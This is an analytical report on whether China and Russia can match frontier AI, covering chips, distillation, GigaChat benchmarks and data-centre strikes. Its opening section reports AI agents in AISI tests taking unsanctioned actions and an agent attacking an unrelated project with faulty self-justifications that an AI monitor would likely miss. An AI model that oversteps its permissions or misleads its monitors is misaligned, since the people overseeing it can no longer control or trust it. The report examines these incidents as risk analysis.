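A state could run such agents very often, so even a low rate of unsanctioned actions would matter. At AISI's overall rate of 8 percent, an operator who made 50 independent runs would have a 99 percent chance of at least one. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would still be about 34 percent. These figures only illustrate how small risks add up over many runs, because nobody knows the rate for a real military operation and most of the 19 actions AISI recorded were fairly minor.

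It is also unclear how far the results apply to Chinese models. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that many models could have done what OpenAI's did, and that no one can keep guardrails on an open-weight model like Kimi K3. His point about guardrails is strong, but his claim about other models is doubtful because five of the seven models in AISI's runs did nothing similar, although they had few chances.

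Weaker models may be less able to carry out such a plan. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 produced biased justifications for its actions more often than Anthropic's less capable models. If this tendency grows with capability, the best Chinese models might show it within a year, given how far they trail. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI, thinks the problem is hard to fix, since it has appeared at several developers that have strong financial incentives to prevent it. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether the problem is inevitable. None of these incidents involved a Russian model.

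### Which danger the incidents bear on

The incidents mostly concern accidental spread, one of the three dangers. Unlike NotPetya, which copied itself wherever it could, the Mythos 5 agent picked an unrelated project and worked out on its own how to attack it. Testing can reveal this tendency, but an operator can't list in advance every wrong target an agent might choose. A person who approves each target is more likely to catch the mistake, provided the agent's explanation is honest. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the July attack because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look justified.

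The incidents are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, since nobody ordered the agents to act as they did. Mitchell considers people who deliberately equip agents to cause harm the more immediate danger, and the campaigns of state-linked groups are much better evidence of that danger. No agent stole a model's weights in AISI's runs, but agents did leave accounts and access details where others could use them. A leak like that would be a serious lapse in a secret operation.

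Supervision takes time to build. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It could not resume most of its testing for about two months, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A service that feels it is losing a race may not accept such a delay.

If a Chinese, Russian or American intelligence service lost control of an agent, outsiders would probably not find out. The service would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. By contrast, AISI published its report a week after discovering the problem, and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out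 that even this kind of oversight is voluntary. In October, the US National Security Agency and two other American agencies published advice on preventing what they call control incidents, in which an agent breaks its limits without anyone telling it to. That advice is also voluntary, and it mainly covers training and testing, so it doesn't reveal how the NSA supervises its own agents.

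## Chips, copied outputs and researchers: can China close the gap?

Building a frontier model takes specialized chips, electricity, training data, good researchers and a lot of money. China has plenty of electricity and many good researchers, but it is short of chips, especially the fast memory that goes into them. Its developers also have less money. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

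Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself.

With a seventh as much computing power, China ought to be further behind than it is. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At that rate, a developer with a seventh as much is about 17 months behind in computing power, but the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind on broad tests. This comparison is rough, since a country's share is a poor guide to how much computing power any one developer has. Still, it suggests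 that Chinese developers make up much of the shortfall in other ways, such as more efficient training, rented chips and distillation.

### Domestic chips and the memory they lack

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of an H100.

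China can probably make enough processors. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would soon have more than enough factory capacity for Huawei. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

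If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Chinese memory factories will have cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but better chips will have raised its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

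Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, it faces the same memory shortage as Huawei and competes with other companies for SMIC's factories.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, it began approving some sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that ten companies got permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but held off buying after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

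Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year, so China's near-term computing power depends partly on its own import policy.

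Smuggling has also been a major source of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates its scale in two ways. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their typical sales. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also look suspicious. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

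Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centers abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that until November 2026, American officials held that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, then issued a rule against using rentals to get around the controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies headquartered in China, Russia and certain other countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule's success will depend on whether data centers can find out who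 really owns their customers.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips through 2025 | About 1.2 million | Implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report |
| Smuggled chips through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Depends on memory supply |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | May never enter mainland China |
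| Rented American chips | Unknown | Between 670,000 and 9 million |

The last row comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which bounds how much compute Chinese companies could be renting but doesn't estimate how much they actually rent.

### How many agents a state could run

Developers need computing power to run models as well as to train them. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them to serve around a billion users. A government that wanted AI agents to search all widely used software for flaws would also need a great deal of computing power, and would compete with its own companies for chips.

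Targeted hacking takes much less computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. That would fit in the memory of about 15 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. One percent of the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch expects in 2026 could hold about 160 copies of the model, and each copy can serve many agents at once. The real number of copies would be somewhat lower because a running model also needs working memory.

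Huawei's chips are also better at running models than their processing power suggests. A model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so its speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its 2028 chip output would have about 1 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's but 3.2 percent of the bandwidth. The chip shortage therefore limits mass use of agents more than it prevents a few hundred of them from attacking foreign ministries.

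### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model in training is the student. A developer that wants to copy another company's closed model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a large number of requests that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers. For code, it can do this automatically by running the program.
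4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

In the last step, the student receives a request and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability, *p*, to the teacher's next word. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a penalty, −ln *p*, which is 2.3 when *p* is 10 percent and 0.22 when *p* is 80 percent. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer as the teacher would.

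A company that distills its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it did not output. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so it learns less from each answer. But the outsider doesn't need the teacher's parameters, which makes distillation much easier than stealing the model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million requests. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet, and claimed that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. A Chinese expert quoted in the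 article said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder."

The US government made similar charges on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, the agencies said the companies spread their activity over many AI providers and cloud platforms to avoid detection. Anthropic said it had stopped further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February.

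China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry has a point about American developers, since Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, and most people in the industry accept distillation of open-weight models. The objection to the Chinese campaigns is that they allegedly used fake accounts to get around a ban. Some legal specialists still doubt that this amounts to theft, because a model's outputs probably don't count as intellectual property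 in the way a book does, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*.

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders can't check. Reuters found independent evidence of the general practice when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that these documents describe researchers and companies using American models to create training data for Qwen and other systems, with encouragement from Beijing. But the documents mostly concern small models for particular uses, so they don't show how much Claude's outputs contributed to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.

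### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation works well for transferring selected skills to a cheaper model, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, because the student model learns only from answers to the requests someone sent. It also doesn't replace ordinary training. If Claude's 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments), they would total 32 billion tokens, while large models typically train on more than ten trillion. The answers would be valuable in the last stages of training, but most of the student's knowledge would have to come from other data.

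Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures from Anthropic and the agencies don't measure it either. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent progress. This is a notable concession because OpenAI has itself made accusations of distillation. Neaher, the Stimson Center analyst, likewise told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

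TikTok's owner, ByteDance, took the opposite approach. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade researchers to distill rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. He evidently expected distillation to save time, but we can't infer from his decision how much time it saved the other companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about seven months further behind without American help, which includes published methods as well as copied outputs.

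Distillers would get little of Mythos 5's hacking ability directly. Anthropic said the campaigns it stopped had targeted its generally available models, and the public version of Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. But distillers could copy Mythos 5's programming ability, and Moonshot found that better programming data also made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking.

Copying a model's outputs is also a poor way to surpass it. A model trained on those outputs can become better than the original through further training, but that takes computing power that China lacks.

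### A stolen model has no lag

A state can steal a model that no company in the country could build. If an intelligence service had copied the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have had the model at once, even though tests of public Chinese models would still have shown a lag of half a year or more. The 1.4-terabyte file would fit on a portable drive, and running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one.

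According to one press account, the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This is unconfirmed. Even if it is true, access that Anthropic can cut off is much less useful than a copy of the weights.

A stolen model would also go out of date as American developers released better ones, and the thieves would not learn from it how to build its successor. It would still be very useful for distillation, because they could train their own models on its outputs without filters or anyone monitoring the number of requests. Because models could be stolen, measured lags are least informative for countries whose own developers are far behind, such as Russia.

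### Electricity, data and talent

Qian has mostly good reasons for discounting China's supposed advantages in these three areas.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian responds that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that Americans have more per person, but these points matter little because a government can direct power to data centers. Qian's better argument is that electricity is useless without chips. Huawei's largest known AI site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI uses. Cheap electricity makes this inefficiency tolerable for Huawei, but the site still has only 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

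Qian writes that only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western internet. Raw data also matters less than it used to. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that initial training on raw text fell from 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while later stages of training rose from 5 to 55 percent. These later stages need specialized tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing them is young. A surveillance state's unusual data about its own citizens would help it build better surveillance tools, but not a better general model.

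The talent argument rests on a few prominent returnees, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. By Qian's figures, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Salaries at Chinese labs are about an eighth of those at American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. DeepSeek has stayed within months of the frontier with so few people, which can also count in China's favor. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Qian says the chip shortage is one reason Chinese labs struggle to recruit from abroad.

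### Catching up or staying behind

The best argument that China will catch up is that its developers have stayed roughly half a year behind with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a moderate increase in chips might help them a lot. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used for training. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

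Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips into a single system by the end of 2026 to make up for the weakness of each chip. Chinese developers who use its chips will find faults in its software and help fix them, as American developers did for Nvidia. The later stages of training may also suit Huawei's chips, because a model spends much of that time generating attempts at tasks, which depends on memory bandwidth. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States after 2030, when it may have its own machines for printing the finest circuits and American data centers may run short of power.

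Until then, the case for a lasting lag is stronger. Epoch calculates that even if China increased its memory production 18-fold by 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia should already make in 2028. Training on Chinese chips has also proved difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. China's stockpile of foreign memory is running out, Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments, and Washington is restricting chip rentals.

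Looser export controls could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Without such imports, China will probably remain behind for the rest of the decade, and the lag could grow if developers rely more on AI agents for research, since those agents also need chips.

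Even with a lag of six to twelve months, China would have a model about as capable as Mythos Preview by sometime in 2027. The chip shortage would then mainly affect how many copies China could run and whether its companies or its security services used them first.

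## What Russia is building

Russia is training large general-purpose models, but on the public evidence none is close to the strongest American ones. The best documented is GigaChat, made by state-controlled Sberbank (also called Sber). The bank presents it as an assistant and a programmer, but it could become a tool for finding software flaws. Anthropic and Moonshot both found that hacking ability grew along with programming ability, and Sberbank reports that GigaChat's largest recent gains were in programming and long tasks.

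### From Ultra Preview to GigaChat 4

Sberbank published the weights of four flagship models in a year. The last two columns show the scores Sberbank reported for fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) and completing tasks through a command line (Terminal-Bench 2).

| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Not given | Not given |
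| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | 42.6% | 13.5% |
| GigaChat 4 | November 26, 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | 80.9% | 71.3% |

All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters at a time. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) explains that each specialized layer of GigaChat 4 contains 256 blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, the layer selects eight experts and adds one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only about 6 percent of its parameters for each token, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests.

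GigaChat 4 can also take in about a million tokens at once, or 2,000 to 2,500 pages, four times as much as its predecessor. Agents need this space because every command they run and every file they open uses some of it. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so four times as much text means sixteen times as many comparisons. GigaChat 3.5 replaced part of this process with linear attention, in which the model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so four times as much text takes only about four times as much work in that part.

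According to Business Standard's *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4, Models Capable of Operating Autonomously* (2026), which reproduces Sberbank's press release, GigaChat 4 can work in the background for several hours and take more than a hundred steps without help. In one demonstration, it turned a classic Mario game into a Mac application by working directly on the cartridge file, without the source code. People who look for flaws in closed software also have to work without source code, but this single example, chosen by the developer, doesn't show that the model can find or exploit flaws.

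The flagship model has an MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. A smaller version with 37 billion parameters can run on a laptop, but its license rules out commercial use.

Yandex's models are harder to judge. They power Alice, the company's voice assistant, and businesses can use them through its cloud service. Yandex released YandexGPT 4, which could handle about 60 pages of text, in October 2024, but that model is too old to indicate what the company can build now.

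### Borrowed designs and original weights

Sberbank says it trains GigaChat from scratch. Its *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* states that the developers did not rely on "foreign base weights," meaning they did not retrain a finished Chinese or American model.

They did borrow designs from DeepSeek. The files of an older Sber model, *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, include code with DeepSeek's name on it. The GigaChat 3 models use DeepSeek's method for compressing the data a model stores about a text. The press release for GigaChat 4 describes a proprietary architecture with linear attention, while Antipov writes that the developers used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant earlier passages. The model may combine the two, but its design is probably less Russian than the press release suggests.

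All of this is consistent with the claim about weights. DeepSeek publishes its designs for others to use, and a developer that copies one still has to collect the data, run the training and fix any problems. Sberbank has also published base versions and intermediate stages of its recent models, which would be odd if it were hiding a retrained foreign model.

Foreign models may also have contributed less visibly, through training data. In its documentation for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber reports that the training data included about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that other models wrote, but doesn't name those models. If some were Chinese or American, GigaChat learned partly by distillation from them, even though its weights are original.

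Sberbank's statement covers only GigaChat, so it doesn't establish whether Yandex's current models start from foreign weights. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin has said Russia needs two or three original models for sensitive uses, not "retrained foreign models." His remark suggests that some Russian developers retrain foreign models, although he named none.

### Sberbank's test results

Sberbank compared GigaChat 4 with five open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and the French model Mistral Large 4. The table combines the scores in the press release with scores Antipov took from the technical report. All the scores are Sberbank's own, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed them.

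| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.5 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation in Russian | 86 | Not given | 73 | 82 | Not given |
| General tasks | 87 | 87 | 82 | 82 | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 71.3 | 61.8 | 71.7 | Not given | 77.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 23.9 | 43.4 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The press release says that GigaChat 4 competes "on equal footing across every evaluated category." The last row doesn't fit that description, since DeepSeek's model answered almost twice as many questions correctly as GigaChat 4 did.

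The comparison includes no American models, so it doesn't measure how far GigaChat 4 is from Claude, GPT or Gemini. It also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model at the time, whose weights had been public for several weeks. It uses Qwen 3.5, although Alibaba had already released a Qwen 3.6 model, which Sberbank compared with its own small model.

GigaChat 4 looks much better on SWE-Bench Verified, where its score of 80.9 percent is close to the 81 percent CAISI measured for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did fairly well on that test and much worse on hacking puzzles and held-out tasks, so GigaChat 4 could have the same weakness.

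Sberbank's figures for its older model also changed. The July paper *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives that model 42.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 13.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, while the November comparison gives it 64.7 and 30.3 percent. The July figures are for a version that answers at once, and the November ones may be for a version that reasons first. Or Sberbank may have changed the harness. A better harness would probably have raised GigaChat 4's scores too, and they would then not be comparable with the scores other developers got in their own harnesses.

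Earlier claims about GigaChat have not held up well. In November 2025 Andrey Belevtsev, who runs Sberbank's technology division, said that Ultra Preview was already the strongest model for tasks in Russian and better than DeepSeek, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок* (2025). Four months later, Sberbank published scores of 45 and 39 for Ultra Preview on two comparisons of answers in Russian. A DeepSeek model from March 2025 scored 72 and 71 on the same comparisons. Ultra Preview also scored lower than Sberbank's previous flagship, GigaChat 2 Max.

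Vedyakhin also said that Ultra Preview was on par with "ChatGPT 5.0." Sberbank later reported that its improved successor, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, won about 38 percent of comparisons with GPT-5 on two sets of Russian requests and slightly more than half on a third. GigaChat 3.5 then won 63 to 71 percent on the same three sets, but it still fixed fewer than half of the software bugs. A model can therefore win such comparisons without being good at long technical tasks.

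There is little outside evidence of how well Russian models perform. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. That ranking is evidence against the claims of 2025, but it predates GigaChat 3.1 and later models.

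There is even less evidence on hacking. Sberbank's documentation for GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5 lists no cyber tests, and the comparisons AISI and CAISI published this year cover Chinese and American models but no Russian ones. These results therefore don't show whether GigaChat 4 is close to GLM-5.3 at hacking or far behind it. Outside testers could find out without Sberbank's permission, since the weights are public.

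### What Russian officials claim

Officials' descriptions of Russia's position don't quite agree. In November 2025, Vedyakhin told Reuters that the United States and China were six to nine months ahead of other countries with their own models, including Russia (*New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, The Straits Times). He expected the gap to grow because sanctions would make it hard for Russia to match the leaders in computing power. But if Ultra Preview had really been on par with GPT-5, which was only about three months old at the time, Russia would have been much less than six months behind.

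By the middle of 2026, Vedyakhin was more modest. In another Reuters interview, relayed by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, he offered to build "sovereign" models for friendly governments. He said these would at first be slower than Anthropic's, xAI's or DeepSeek's models and less intelligent in some areas, but would fit the buyer's traditional values. He was describing custom versions for foreign customers, but Sberbank would presumably build them from GigaChat, and a company with a better model would have said so in a sales pitch.

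A week earlier, President Vladimir Putin had said that Russia was one of three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive uses such as government and defense. Vedyakhin had counted seven countries with home-grown AI, but both counts could be right if only three of the seven can build models for defense. Putin's claim is more about independence than quality, and a defense ministry may prefer a mediocre model free of foreign control to an excellent one from abroad. His statement suggests that Moscow wants such models but offers little evidence that they are good.

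In November 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said that the new GigaChat was approaching the leading Chinese models, such as DeepSeek. His claim is defensible on Sberbank's own numbers. In July, GigaChat 3.5 averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, while DeepSeek V3.2, by then about seven months old, averaged 61.0. On Terminal-Bench 2, GigaChat 4 is roughly level with GLM-5.3, which was then three months old. The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the American ones on broad tests. If GigaChat 4 really is as good as GLM-5.3, it is about nine months behind the United States, at the upper end of Vedyakhin's estimate from a year earlier.

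This is close to a best case, because it relies on Sberbank's figures and on a test that suits GigaChat 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap would be much longer. Kiselev's verdict that Russia is not even a contender is fair if he means the race to build the strongest model, but Russia can still train a large, useful one.

Newsbeast's *Παρά τις φιλοδοξίες του Πούτιν, η Ρωσία μένει πολύ πίσω* quotes Yuri Podorozhny, a former technology manager who helped develop Russia's equivalents of Google Maps and Netflix, as saying that Russia is years behind and can't catch up. He left Russia in 2022 and spoke before the 2026 releases. His judgment is probably based more on Russia's lack of money and people than on what GigaChat can do today.

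### Chips

Western sanctions have made advanced chips scarce and expensive in Russia. Sberbank had obtained only 9,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to a Radio Free Europe report cited by United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. If these were all H100s, they would amount to about half a percent of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. Newsbeast reports that Russian companies depend on intermediaries in third countries for everything from powerful chips to ChatGPT subscriptions.

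Even so, 9,000 chips are enough to train a model like GigaChat 4. As a rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes six operations per active parameter for every token. With 41 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this comes to

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If Sberbank had only H100s and used them for nothing else, this stage would take about 16 days. With older chips, it might take two months.

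Russia can therefore train a model of this size despite sanctions, but they limit how often it can try, since developers run many experiments before a large training run. Sberbank says it ran 1,500 while developing GigaChat 3.5, according to Sia.ru's *Сбер представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. The same chips may also have to serve GigaChat's users, who numbered almost 20 million a month in late 2025. Training a model that needed 20 times as much computing power would occupy all 9,000 chips for most of a year.

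Russia hopes to get more chips from China. During Putin's visit there in May 2026, Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat, according to Dnes.bg. Vedyakhin declined to give details and called the talks commercial. He also said that another obstacle is most existing models' dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Supply may be the bigger problem. Huawei is short of memory and can't meet demand in China, so Beijing would have to put Russian customers ahead of some Chinese companies.

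### Money, people and electricity

Outside investors put only about $30 million into Russian AI companies in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion, according to Newsbeast. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because Sberbank can pay for GigaChat itself, but its resources are also limited. In late November 2026, the New York Times published a report on how the war is undermining Russia's AI ambitions. In UNIAN's summary, *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*, the Russian technology investor Stepan Gershuni says a serious attempt to build a competitor would cost several billion or even tens of billions of dollars. He says Russian businesses don't have that much money and the government seems to be spending its money on other things.

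The war also drove away many of the people who could build such models. United24 Media cites an estimate in The Times that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of Russia's digital workforce, left in 2022. Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames the war, sanctions and emigration for widening Russia's technological gap with other countries.

Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign negotiations, told the AI Journey conference in November that Russia could power data centers more cheaply than any other country and build them for both Americans and Chinese, according to HeadTopics' *ズベルバンクがAIモデル「GigaChat」最新版発表*. But about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in Moscow and St. Petersburg, where the grids are close to their limits. "There is simply no capacity," said Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex.

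Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, a Serbian summary of a Moscow Times report, gives a forecast of 66 megawatts of new data center capacity for the Moscow region in 2026, a third of what developers had planned, and about 15 megawatts for St. Petersburg. The combined total is less than half the power of Huawei's single AI site at Horinger. Gref complained in September that Sberbank was not competing on equal terms with Chinese companies, which he said face practically no capacity limits. He has a point about electricity and buildings, but Chinese developers would be unlikely to agree that they face no limits on chips.

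### Drone strikes on data centers

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centers in ten days, after Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine. The New Indian Express's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* lists three Yandex sites, including one at Sasovo that housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but not three in four days. Drones also struck Sberbank's data center and AI hub at Balakovo, and a site serving the social network VKontakte.

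According to Kurir, the damaged sites held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex restored access to about 97 percent of its cloud customers' data and lost the rest for good.

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, says the strikes set Russia far back in AI. This seems likely for Yandex if they badly damaged its supercomputers. Sberbank was still able to release GigaChat 4 six weeks after the strike on Balakovo, probably because it had finished most of the training and the site was still under construction. Any effect on GigaChat will show up in later models, which may be delayed for lack of the computing power that Balakovo was meant to provide.

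The government now wants to build data centers far from the front. Putin has approved a program for the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where disused mines could shield them from drones. This might solve both the electricity and safety problems, but not quickly, and Russia would still have to import the chips.

### Political censorship and dangerous capabilities

The Russian state restricts its models' output. A GigaChat developer told the New York Times that the security services check whether the model's answers conform to "traditional values," according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*. GigaChat refuses to give specific examples of how Putin's opponents criticize him and responds that the topic is sensitive.

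Yandex's Alice is just as cautious. Adevărul's *Paranoia lui Putin în raport cu tehnologia* describes a test in which reporters from The Times asked about Luhansk, a Ukrainian city that Russia claims. Alice first placed it in Ukraine, then corrected itself and refused to answer. But former president Dmitry Medvedev called Alice a coward when it refused to answer a question about Ukrainian monuments to the nationalist Stepan Bandera.

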